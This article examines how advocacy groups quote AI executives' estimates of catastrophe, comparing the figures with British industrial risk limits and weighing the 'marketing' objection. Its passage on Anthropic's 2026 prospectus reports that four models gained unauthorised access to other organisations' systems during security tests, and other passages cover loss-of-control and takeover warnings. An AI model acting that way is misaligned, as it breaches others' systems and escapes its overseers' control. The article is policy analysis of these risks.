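# Advocacy campaigns that quote AI executives' own catastrophe odds back at them

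## What AI executives have said about the chance of catastrophe

The heads of several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have said publicly that it could cause a disaster for civilisation or kill everyone, and some have given the chance as a percentage. Advocacy groups that want governments to restrict AI, or want a pause in training more capable models, quote these remarks in advertisements and open letters, at protests, and before legislators. The own-words argument is a case for restricting AI based on what AI executives have said about its dangers.

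Most of the remarks come from people at four frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI, co-founded and runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. Demis Hassabis leads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and Sundar Pichai is Google's chief executive. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at practically every task. Altman described OpenAI in June 2025 as "a superintelligence research company".

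People in the field use the shorthand p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Although it is written like a mathematical probability, the number is a personal judgement, because nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. "Doom" is also loosely defined. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* calls it a catch-all for several paths to disaster, from people using AI to design biological weapons to systems slipping out of human control. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a civilisation. That includes extinction, the death of all humans, but also harm that leaves most people alive, and speakers often do not make clear which they mean.

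### The remarks and their settings

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence, keeps a public page of such quotations. The wording and months in the table come from that page. ControlAI is a party to the dispute, and most of the quotations on its page are a sentence or two cut from a longer conversation.

| Speaker and date | Occasion | Words | Event described | Time span | Number |
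|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2015 | Post on his blog | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Extinction, in a ranking of threats | None | None |
| Altman, July 2015 | Conference appearance | "AI will probably, most likely, lead to the end of the world" | End of the world | None | None |
| Altman, January 2023 | Interview at a StrictlyVC event | "lights out for all of us" | "The bad case" | None | None |
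| Altman, Hassabis and others, May 2023 | Joint statement | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Extinction | None | None |
| Amodei, October 2023 | *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a podcast | "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Catastrophe | None | 10–25% |
| Musk, February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | "only 20% chance of annihilation" | Annihilation | None | 20% |
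| Musk, March 2025 | Interview with Senator Ted Cruz | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Robots annihilating humanity | 5 to 10 years | 10–20% |
| Pichai, June 2025 | Lex Fridman's podcast | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | p(doom), undefined | None | None |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Interview with Axios | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | A very bad outcome, undefined | None | 25% |
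| Altman, October 2025 | Answer to a question | "Yes" | Greatest threat to mankind's existence | None | None |

Altman's lines are the most vivid in the table, but none contains a number. In his February 2015 blog post, some months before he helped to found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably" the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That ranking does not show how large the threat is, since the greatest of several small dangers may itself be small. In October 2025 he answered "Yes" when asked whether he still thought so. ControlAI paraphrases the question and leaves out the "probably", so the answer shows little more than that Altman had kept the ranking.

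Altman's July 2015 remark goes furthest. "Probably, most likely" ordinarily means better than even odds, which would put him above every percentage in the table. But he went on to say that in the meantime there would be great companies built with serious machine learning. That sounds like a joke about his own industry, which is a reason not to treat the first half of the sentence as an estimate. In January 2023, he described "the bad case" as "lights out for all of us", pausing partway through to add that he thought this was important to say. He didn't say how likely he thought that outcome was.

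The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, which places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Besides Altman and Hassabis, ControlAI lists Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, among its signatories. Heads of rival companies signed the same prepared text, so nobody can dismiss it as a slip in conversation. The statement gives no probability, so someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 per cent and someone who thinks it is 50 per cent could both sign it.

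Amodei has given a number twice, and both times he described the outcome broadly. In October 2023 he gave a range, hedged with "might be somewhere between", and two years later he gave only the top of that range. His other warnings include no odds. In 2017 he said he could see no reason in principle why an artificial general intelligence could not destroy humanity, and in January 2026 he judged the world "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. He also called for slower development that month.

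In an optimistic forecast in February 2025, Musk put the probability of a good outcome at about 80 per cent and gave "annihilation" as the only alternative. A month later Senator Cruz asked him how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was, and then over what period. Musk supplied the odds and the dates, but the extreme event came from Cruz's question. Musk's reply is the only entry in the table with a number, a definite event and a time span.

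Pichai's remark changes meaning the most when read with the sentences before it. He argued that if p(doom) really were high, all of humanity would at some point line up to prevent the disaster, so the danger has a "self-modulating aspect". He said this made him optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios. The "underlying risk" he thought "pretty high" seems to be the risk before people respond to it. Quoting only the last clause is accurate but leaves out his conclusion.

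### Why the percentages do not line up

Amodei's 25 per cent looks gloomier than Musk's 20 per cent, but the two figures do not support that comparison. Amodei was speaking of things going very badly, and Musk of annihilation. The two events stand in a simple relation:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a catastrophe)

If Amodei's 25 per cent is his probability of a catastrophe, his probability of extinction depends on what share of such catastrophes he thinks would kill everyone. If he thought half would, it would be 12.5 per cent. If he thought one in ten would, it would be 2.5 per cent. He did not give that share in either remark, so his figure sets a maximum for his probability of extinction but no minimum. Musk's figure is for annihilation, so his probability of a catastrophe must be at least as high.

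Journalists easily confuse a civilisation-scale catastrophe with human extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent as his probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei had given that range for something going wrong on the scale of civilisation, which includes outcomes short of extinction.

A second difference between the estimates is the period they cover, and it can matter more than the first. If the danger were the same every year, Musk's reply to Cruz would imply anything from about 1 per cent a year (10 per cent over ten years) to about 4.4 per cent a year (20 per cent over five). Amodei gave no period in the quoted sentence, and his 25 per cent would come to roughly 2.8 per cent a year over the next decade or 0.3 per cent a year over the next century. The danger is unlikely to stay constant while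 the models improve, so these rates are not forecasts, but they show how much the meaning of an estimate depends on its period. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made this point in a June 2011 reply that ControlAI also lists. He thought humans would probably die out eventually, with technology playing some part, but he separated that from extinction within a year of human-level AI, for which his answer was "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

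A speaker's public estimate may also differ from their private one. Campaigners quote Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, alongside the executives, though he does not run a company. Axios gives his estimate of the chance of extinction as 10 to 20 per cent. In June 2024 Hinton said that he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent, but did not usually say so because other people thought it was lower. Inside AI laboratories, Axios adds, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Listeners used to failure rates for aircraft or medicines will take it for a measurement.

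### The staff warnings of September 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, the quotation lists drew mainly on chief executives, founders and well-known scientists. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and explained why on X. In a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", and his post drew over 110 million views.

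Two senior colleagues who were still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger leads its work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match what its makers intend. He agreed that staff believed AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years.

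Hubinger's sentence is more exact than almost anything in the table. He named the event and the period, but his figure is a minimum, so his private estimate could be 11 per cent or 60. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, a Reuters report, lost some of that precision by describing his estimate as the probability that AI "could kill humans", without the "all".

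Coxon and Marks, by contrast, were describing what other people think. According to Coxon, many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but voice fear in private. Marks wrote that concern generally rises with seniority. If they are right, executives understate their beliefs in public. But Axios does not quote either man naming an executive or repeating a private remark, so readers have only their word for it.

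Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who joined its board the same week, also warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Christiano wrote that most people could die if humans permanently lost control of a superintelligence, but he gave no percentage.

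### Anthropic's prospectus

Seven weeks later, on 26 October, Anthropic included a warning of its own in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, before it can sell shares to the American public. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business and how investors might lose their money. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

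News reports on Anthropic's IPO filing most often quoted its statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". As Boston 25 News quotes the passage, it concerns advanced systems that lack sufficient safeguards and oversight, "particularly if such systems were misused, replicated, weaponized" or left to run with a high degree of autonomy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the filing attributes the concern to people "within our organization" as well as to outside researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. Anthropic therefore acknowledges that some of its own people fear an existential disaster, but it does not adopt their view as the company's estimate, and the passage gives no probability or date.

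The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing takes up 93 of its 335 pages. Reuters, which saw a draft in September, counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in a main body of 261. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. Length alone is weak evidence of alarm, because much of the section covers ordinary matters such as computing contracts, key staff and competitors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, who notes that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks when they go public.

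The unusual passages are more specific. Anthropic warns that its models' capabilities may grow faster than its ability to develop safety measures for them. It discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It also doubts that the insurance industry as a whole has "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in a passage that Nolan quotes.

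Some readers thought Anthropic had still said too little. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company tells investors a great deal about their own risks but tells everyone else very little. This is partly because risk factors are meant to tell investors how they might lose money. For that reason, The State of AI, an industry website, had predicted before the filing that lawyers would describe extinction risk in terms of regulatory exposure, damage to reputation and legal liability, and Anthropic largely did so. It warns, for example, that a serious accident with any company's model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation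 that "could adversely affect our business".

Anthropic lists its executives' warnings among the risks to investors. The headline of Nolan's article includes Amodei's reputation as one of the risk factors. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, Anthropic tells investors that its executives' positions and statements have already drawn criticism from influential politicians, industry figures and regulators. The company also says its public stance on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its employees.

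Unlike an interview, a prospectus exposes the people behind it to liability under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Buyers of the shares can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the registration statement and the banks that underwrote the offering. They can do so if the registration statement contained a false statement of a material fact, or left out a fact that investors needed in order not to be misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. Buyers do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Once they have shown a material falsehood, the company has very few defences, but directors and banks can avoid liability by proving that they took reasonable care. The SEC does not vouch for the contents, and Anthropic states on its cover page that the commission has not judged the document's "accuracy or adequacy". The incentive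 to be accurate comes instead from the risk of being sued.

An executive who gives a percentage on a podcast has not signed anything like that. The general rule against securities fraud covers spoken remarks, but an investor suing under it has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that the falsehood caused a loss. That would be very hard to prove about a p(doom), which is an opinion about the future. The public also could not yet buy Anthropic's shares when Amodei gave his two figures.

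A company is more likely to be held liable to investors who lose money for hiding a risk than for warning of too many, so careful lawyers include even remote risks. The phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is good evidence that Anthropic and its advisers thought the danger too serious, or too widely discussed among its own staff, to leave out, but it is poor evidence of how likely they think the danger is.

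## How the argument from the executives' own words works

Campaigners quote the executives to support four conclusions: that AI is dangerous, that the people building it are reckless, that it imposes a risk no other industry is allowed to impose, and that nobody asked the public. A slogan such as "they admit it could kill us all" can suggest all four at once. Each conclusion has its own premises, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

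### The four arguments

The argument from admission treats a warning as testimony against interest, meaning a statement that appears to harm the person who makes it.

1. People seldom say things that harm their own interests unless they believe them.
2. An executive who calls his own product deadly harms his own interests.
3. He knows the product better than almost anyone.
4. Therefore the product is probably dangerous.

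Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* relies on the first two premises. It notes that the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement ranked their own product with pandemics and nuclear war, and that "Nobody held a gun to their heads." But those two premises show only that an executive is sincere. The inference from his sincerity to real danger depends on his judgement, and if campaigners also quote his percentage, that figure has to be roughly right.

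The argument from recklessness concerns the speaker.

1. The executive believes that the AI he is building has a substantial chance of killing everyone.
2. A person who knowingly exposes others to a substantial chance of death, without a good enough reason, is reckless.
3. The executive has no good enough reason.
4. Therefore he is reckless, and somebody else should control what he builds.

An executive's belief that AI is dangerous is enough to show recklessness, even if the belief is wrong. Similarly, a man who fires into a crowd with a gun he thinks is loaded is reckless even if the gun is empty. The argument can therefore show that an executive is reckless without showing that AI is dangerous.

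Most of the dispute is over the third premise. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, considers the risk from current models low. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he fears "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, this process is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company claims it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Nolan quotes a passage in which Anthropic says its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Hubinger's colleague Marks cited commercial pressure as one reason companies push ahead.

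Commercial pressure is a poor excuse for endangering everyone, but executives have better ones, such as the size of the benefits or the claim that a rival would build the same thing anyway. Musk made the argument from benefits in The Economist's interview *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), saying that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for all.

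The industrial-risk argument compares AI with other hazardous businesses.

1. Regulators do not let other industries expose the public to a chance of death above a certain limit.
2. AI development exposes the public to a chance above that limit.
3. The same limit should apply to AI.
4. Therefore AI development should stop until the chance is below it.

This argument works only if the executive's figure is accurate, at least to the right order of magnitude, whether or not the executive believes it.

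The argument from consent runs as follows.

1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death unless they, or a government acting for them, have agreed.
2. AI companies are exposing everyone to such a risk.
3. Neither the public nor any government acting for it has agreed.
4. Therefore the companies should stop until they have that agreement.

The argument requires the risk to be real and serious, but it doesn't depend on a particular percentage. An executive's belief alone supports only the weaker conclusion that someone who thinks he is endangering people ought to ask them first, even if he later turns out to have been wrong about the danger.

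### Musk's figure and the British safety limit

Britain has published the kind of limit that the industrial-risk argument needs. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into broadly acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for people who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", and at 1 in 1,000 for workers. Above the boundary, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless it can be made safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it.

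Musk's reply to Senator Cruz in March 2025 covered several years, so a comparison requires a yearly rate. If the chance of disaster is the same every year, and p is the chance over a period of n years, the yearly chance r is:

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

Musk gave ranges of 10 to 20 per cent and five to ten years but did not say how their endpoints pair up, so there are four combinations. Because annihilation would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens.

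| Chance of annihilation | Period | Chance per year | Multiple of the 1 in 10,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 105 |
| 10% | 5 years | 2.1% | 209 |
| 20% | 10 years | 2.2% | 221 |
| 20% | 5 years | 4.4% | 436 |

Even the lowest of these rates would roughly double a typical person's chance of dying in a given year, which HSE puts at about 1 in 100, averaged over a lifetime. That rate is also nearly 16,000 times the annual risk from gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide in Britain in the late 1990s, which was 1 in 1,510,000.

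The second premise holds if the true chance of everyone dying within ten years is above roughly 1 in 1,000. Musk's lowest estimate is about a hundred times that, so he could have greatly overestimated the risk and it would still exceed the limit.

The yearly chance is unlikely to be constant, but the industry would still breach the limit in at least one year, because a ten-year average of 1 per cent requires at least one year at 1 per cent or more. The variation does affect what campaigners can reasonably demand. If Hubinger is right that today's models pose little danger, the breaches are still to come, and the argument supports halting the training of more powerful models but not withdrawing existing ones. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants an international treaty to stop such training, takes this position. Its *FAQ* states that current models are not an existential threat and that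 most of the next ones probably won't be.

The same formula doesn't work for Amodei's 25 per cent because the figure has no time period from which to set n. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he gave the figure at a conference when asked about his p(doom), a term he said he hated.

The British limit applies to an individual's chance of dying, but Amodei was talking about things going "really, really badly", which many people might survive. If he had meant everyone's death, campaigners could fairly answer that the period hardly matters, since 25 per cent would have to be spread over about 2,900 years to fall within the limit. But if the bad outcome killed one person in a thousand, 25 per cent over ten years would give each person a chance of dying of about 1 in 35,000 a year. That is well inside the limit, although eight million people would die if it happened. HSE has a separate test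 for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Amodei's figure would fail that test over any ordinary period, but HSE designed it for single industrial sites and warns against applying it directly to very different risks.

The word "may" in "no other industry may impose such a risk" also makes the limits sound stricter than they are. HSE describes its figures as guidelines to "be interpreted with commonsense" and adds that the limits "rarely bite". Most industries keep risks far below the limits, and public alarm usually determines whether a risk is acceptable before anyone applies the figures.

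A more serious difficulty is where the executives' odds come from. Guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation shows how engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident. In a simplified example, records from similar plants suggest that the main water pumps fail about once in 100 years. The shutdown system fails about once in every 100,000 times the reactor needs it. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 10 million chance per year that the pumps fail and the reactor then keeps running. Such estimates are imprecise, according to the guidance, but an inspector can check each step.

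Musk's number has no such steps behind it. Reilly, in *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*, asks how Musk can assign odds at all to the behaviour of something more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Musk had given the same 10 to 20 per cent the previous October, at a conference in Riyadh, as the chance that AI "goes bad". Because he used the same estimate for two different events, it looks more like a general expression of worry than a calculation.

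Defenders of the industry can fairly say that the British limit and Musk's guess are different kinds of number. But a nuclear operator who told inspectors that nobody could calculate the chance of a meltdown would probably not get a licence. This suggests a better version of the industrial-risk argument that needs no percentage. Other industries must show that a potentially lethal process is safe enough before they run it, and AI companies have not done so. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence is direct evidence for this version. It still requires some credible reason to think that AI could be lethal, because regulators do not make companies rule out dangers that there is no good reason to expect.

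British radiation limits are stricter for the public than for nuclear workers because, as ONR explains, workers know the risks and have some choice, whereas the public "cannot choose whether to be exposed or not". Regulators do not ask each person for consent, however. HSE based its disaster test on the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, the operators made improvements, and ministers then judged the remaining risk just tolerable. If that process counts as consent, AI companies could in principle obtain it, so the argument from consent supports a public decision about AI, but not necessarily a ban.

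### Boarding the aeroplane

PauseAI asks its readers to imagine being invited on a test flight of a new aeroplane whose engineers think it has a 14 per cent chance of crashing, and then asks, "Would you enter that plane?" The 14 per cent is the mean answer of AI researchers in general, not of executives, and the researchers' median answer is 5 per cent. A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up, so the median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. Few people would board a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing either.

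Other differences matter more. A flight lasts hours, while the researchers' estimates concern an outcome that might be decades away. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they break, so a 14 per cent estimate from them would rest on a kind of evidence that AI researchers lack. A passenger also loses little by staying on the ground, whereas AI's supporters expect great benefits from the technology. Musk told Cruz that "extreme prosperity for all" was 80 per cent likely. A patient with a fatal illness that AI might cure could sensibly accept odds that a healthy tourist would refuse.

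That patient would also be accepting the odds for everyone else. The comparison with an airline passenger is too favorable to the companies, because a passenger can refuse to board, while nobody can opt out of the risk from AI.

Axios's version of the analogy fits the facts better. In it, Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still does not know how to make it safe. Like Hubinger's warning, this one comes from inside the company and concerns a future product. A passenger could reasonably board today's flight and still want the authorities to stop Boeing from building the next model.

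Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, put the comparison to Musk in July 2026. She asked whether he still thought the chance of killer robots ending humanity was 10 to 20 per cent, and then whether he would board one of his own rockets at those odds. Musk did not repeat the figure. He said the risk was "not zero", that he had decided to look on the bright side, and that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to. In a transcript, his answer to the rocket question is "Yes, but you can't do anything about it", but the two speakers are mixed up around that point.

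### The marketing objection

The argument from admission fails if the warnings help the people who give them. According to the marketing objection, they do, by making the companies' products look powerful or by shaping regulation in the companies' favour. In the Atlantic article *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, Wong (2023) raised this objection to the extinction statement within days of its release. He called the industry signatories "the merchants of artificial intelligence" and noted that they had just spent weeks touring and calling for limited regulation.

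Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* collected similar reactions. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker thought it drew attention away from AI's existing harms, such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and stolen data. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the signatories were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'" and called this bluffing.

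Kayser-Bril (2026) states the objection most fully, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. He starts in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by saying more research was needed. Other industries copied them. He argues that even nuclear power companies always played down the chance or the scale of an accident, while AI executives talk up a future catastrophe, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them.

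Kayser-Bril offers a sequence of events as evidence. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, a law aimed at documented problems such as discrimination. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules in the United States. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril also recalls that in 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block plans for a high-speed railway in California.

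The sequence shows that the warnings may have been useful to the companies, but it is weak evidence of why executives gave them. An executive who sincerely wanted everyone to stop might still carry on if his rivals kept going. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that there was any secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked. His comparison with tobacco can also support the view that the warnings are sincere. If every other dangerous industry has found it profitable to deny its dangers, the AI industry is unusual in admitting its own, and candour is one possible explanation.

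Another version of the objection concerns regulation. Large companies have departments to deal with strict rules and small ones do not, so TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* argues that alarm could leave AI development to a few firms. Yann LeCun, for years a leading AI researcher at Facebook (later Meta), has been one of the most vocal critics accusing AI companies of spreading fear to capture their regulators.

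This version of the objection does not require anyone to be lying, since an executive can believe a warning and also profit from it. TheWrap allows that the companies may not be consciously trying to block competitors, and Rushkoff, in an email to Popular Science, wrote of the signatories, "They mean well. Most of them." The objection weakens the premise that warnings go against the speaker's interests. The industrial-risk argument and the argument from consent lose some supporting testimony but otherwise hold, because they concern the risk and not the motives of whoever describes it.

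### Replies to the objection

Most heads of the largest technology companies have played down the danger of AI, although their companies have the most AI to sell and ought to be spreading fear if fear sold it. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook replied "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. In June 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most large models, told The New Yorker the same year that he had never worried about the technology at all. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, and brought LeCun along for support, to get Musk to tone down his warnings because Zuckerberg feared what lawmakers would think of companies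 like Facebook.

These men clearly did not think that predicting doom was good publicity, but they ran established businesses with a great deal to lose from regulation. A young company that needs money, staff and attention may gain from a warning that would only hurt Microsoft, so their example is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic isn't issuing warnings for publicity.

Some warnings also predate any product they could have advertised. PauseAI points out that writers and academics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell raised the danger long before the companies did and had no AI to sell. Altman wrote his February 2015 post before OpenAI existed. When the post came up at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, he talked about jobs and the economy, which would be odd if he were using the risk of extinction as advertising.

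PauseAI exaggerates when it adds that Altman almost never explicitly mentioned the danger between 2015 and 2023. He gave his "lights out for all of us" warning in January 2023, four months before the hearing. That November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." He may have changed his mind, or grown more careful as OpenAI gained investors and lawyers. A cynic could equally say that he stoked fear while it attracted support and stopped when it began to hurt him.

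The third reply is that Anthropic repeated the warning in a prospectus, where misleading statements carry legal liability. That liability makes pure invention unlikely, but it also encourages companies to list even remote dangers. The prospectus is not fully independent of the earlier warnings either. Before the filing, The State of AI noted that if Anthropic underplayed the risk, its own head of alignment, Hubinger, would be on public record contradicting it. The lawyers therefore had good reason to mention the danger whatever the directors believed.

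### How far a warning should move a suspicious listener

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much suspicion should count. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular executive really believes in the danger. She thinks a believer has a 50 per cent chance of warning the public, since many would keep quiet, and a non-believer has a 20 per cent chance of doing so for the publicity. If the executive gives a warning, she should raise her estimate that the executive believes in the danger to about 71 per cent.

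Now picture 100 such executives. Fifty are believers, and 25 of them give a warning. The other fifty are not, and 10 of them give a warning anyway. Of the 35 who warn, 25 are sincere, which is 71 per cent. As a formula:

P(sincere, given a warning) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.25 / 0.35 ≈ 0.71

So a listener who takes the marketing objection seriously should still raise her confidence that the executive is sincere from 50 to 71 per cent. If she had started at 20 per cent, she would reach 38. If she thought non-believers were just as likely as believers to give warnings, her confidence should not change. If the example of Zuckerberg, Bezos and Nadella convinced her that non-believers hardly ever give warnings, and she lowered her estimate of the chance that one would from 20 per cent to 5, her confidence would rise from 50 to 91 per cent.

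A long list of quotations should count for less than its length suggests. Two independent warnings could raise a reader's estimate of the danger from 50 to 86 per cent, but two warnings from the same executive should raise it less, because whatever prompted the first probably prompted the second. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to rivals who sign a joint statement.

### Sincere but possibly wrong

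All of these percentages concern what the executive believes. Inferring from his belief that AI is dangerous is a further and much weaker step. Suppose the listener is now certain that he is sincere, and that she had previously put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent. She thinks that if the danger is real, there is an 80 per cent chance that someone in his job would be worried. If it is not real, she still puts that chance at 40 per cent, because people who worry about AI are unusually likely to work on it. Bayes' rule then raises her estimate of catastrophe from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent. If she put the chance of worry about an unreal danger at only 10 per cent, her estimate would rise to 14 per cent.

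PauseAI acknowledges this kind of selection among AI safety researchers, whose estimates range from 2 to 97 per cent and average 30. It also applies to executives, which creates an awkward trade-off for campaigners. Altman was worried before he ran OpenAI, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it also means that he did not learn of the danger by running the company, so his warning on that point is not based on inside knowledge.

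Campaigners also face the charge that they trust executives only about danger. PauseAI, for example, applauds OpenAI for taking extinction seriously but rejects what it describes as OpenAI's view that a pause is impossible. It is defensible to believe people when they admit something awkward and to be wary when they say something that suits them. It is also consistent to think that an executive is right about a danger but unfit to manage it. But anyone who cites Musk's 20 per cent as an expert estimate should accept that the same estimate includes an 80 per cent chance of prosperity, though they can still argue that 20 per cent is far too high a risk.

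The rule is harder to apply to the warnings themselves, because part of each warning is flattering. Leaving aside disasters that less capable AI could cause:

P(catastrophe within ten years) = P(superintelligence within ten years) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence)

Investors hope to hear that superintelligence is likely, so only the second factor, the chance that it would kill everyone, is awkward for an AI company. Musk told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. A campaigner who distrusts executives when they promote their products should discount the first factor. Suppose that Musk's 20 per cent came from an 80 per cent chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 25 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone. Cutting the 80 per cent to 20 and keeping the 25 would leave 5 per cent over the decade, or about half a per cent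 a year, which is still some fifty times the British limit.

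## Quotation lists and paid advertisements

ControlAI keeps one of the more careful collections of quotations about the dangers of AI. It dates each remark, links to the source, marks cuts with dots and puts its own insertions in square brackets. It lists AI industry leaders before scientists, philosophers and policy specialists, which suits an argument based on what the industry itself has admitted.

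The heading "Industry leaders" is broad. Its sixteen entries include Bill Gates, who no longer runs Microsoft, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Only four of the sixteen give a percentage chance of disaster: Amodei, Musk, Legg and Buterin, who said in August 2025 that he was "at 12%".

ControlAI also labels people with their later job titles, which can mislead. Alexandr Wang appears as Meta's chief AI officer beside a sentence from March 2025, when he was still running Scale AI, a data company. In it, he calls "omnicide", the killing of everyone, the worst foreseeable outcome of a "Superintelligence Manhattan Project". He was warning about a government-style crash programme, not Meta's products.

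Some of the strongest quotations about executives come from other people. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, said in August 2024 that the companies "think there's maybe a 5 or 10% chance" of losing control and facing extinction. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said in May 2023 that he had met nobody in the AI laboratories who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1 per cent. Both may be right, but their remarks are hearsay, and a campaigner who presents them as admissions by the companies overstates them. ControlAI at least lists each remark under the speaker's name.

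### From quotations to a campaign

ControlAI cites the heads of AI companies on its campaign site to support a ban on superintelligence. The site's headline is that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". Below it, ControlAI lists three of the most cited AI researchers "and even the CEOs of the leading AI companies", Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, all of whom signed the extinction statement of May 2023.

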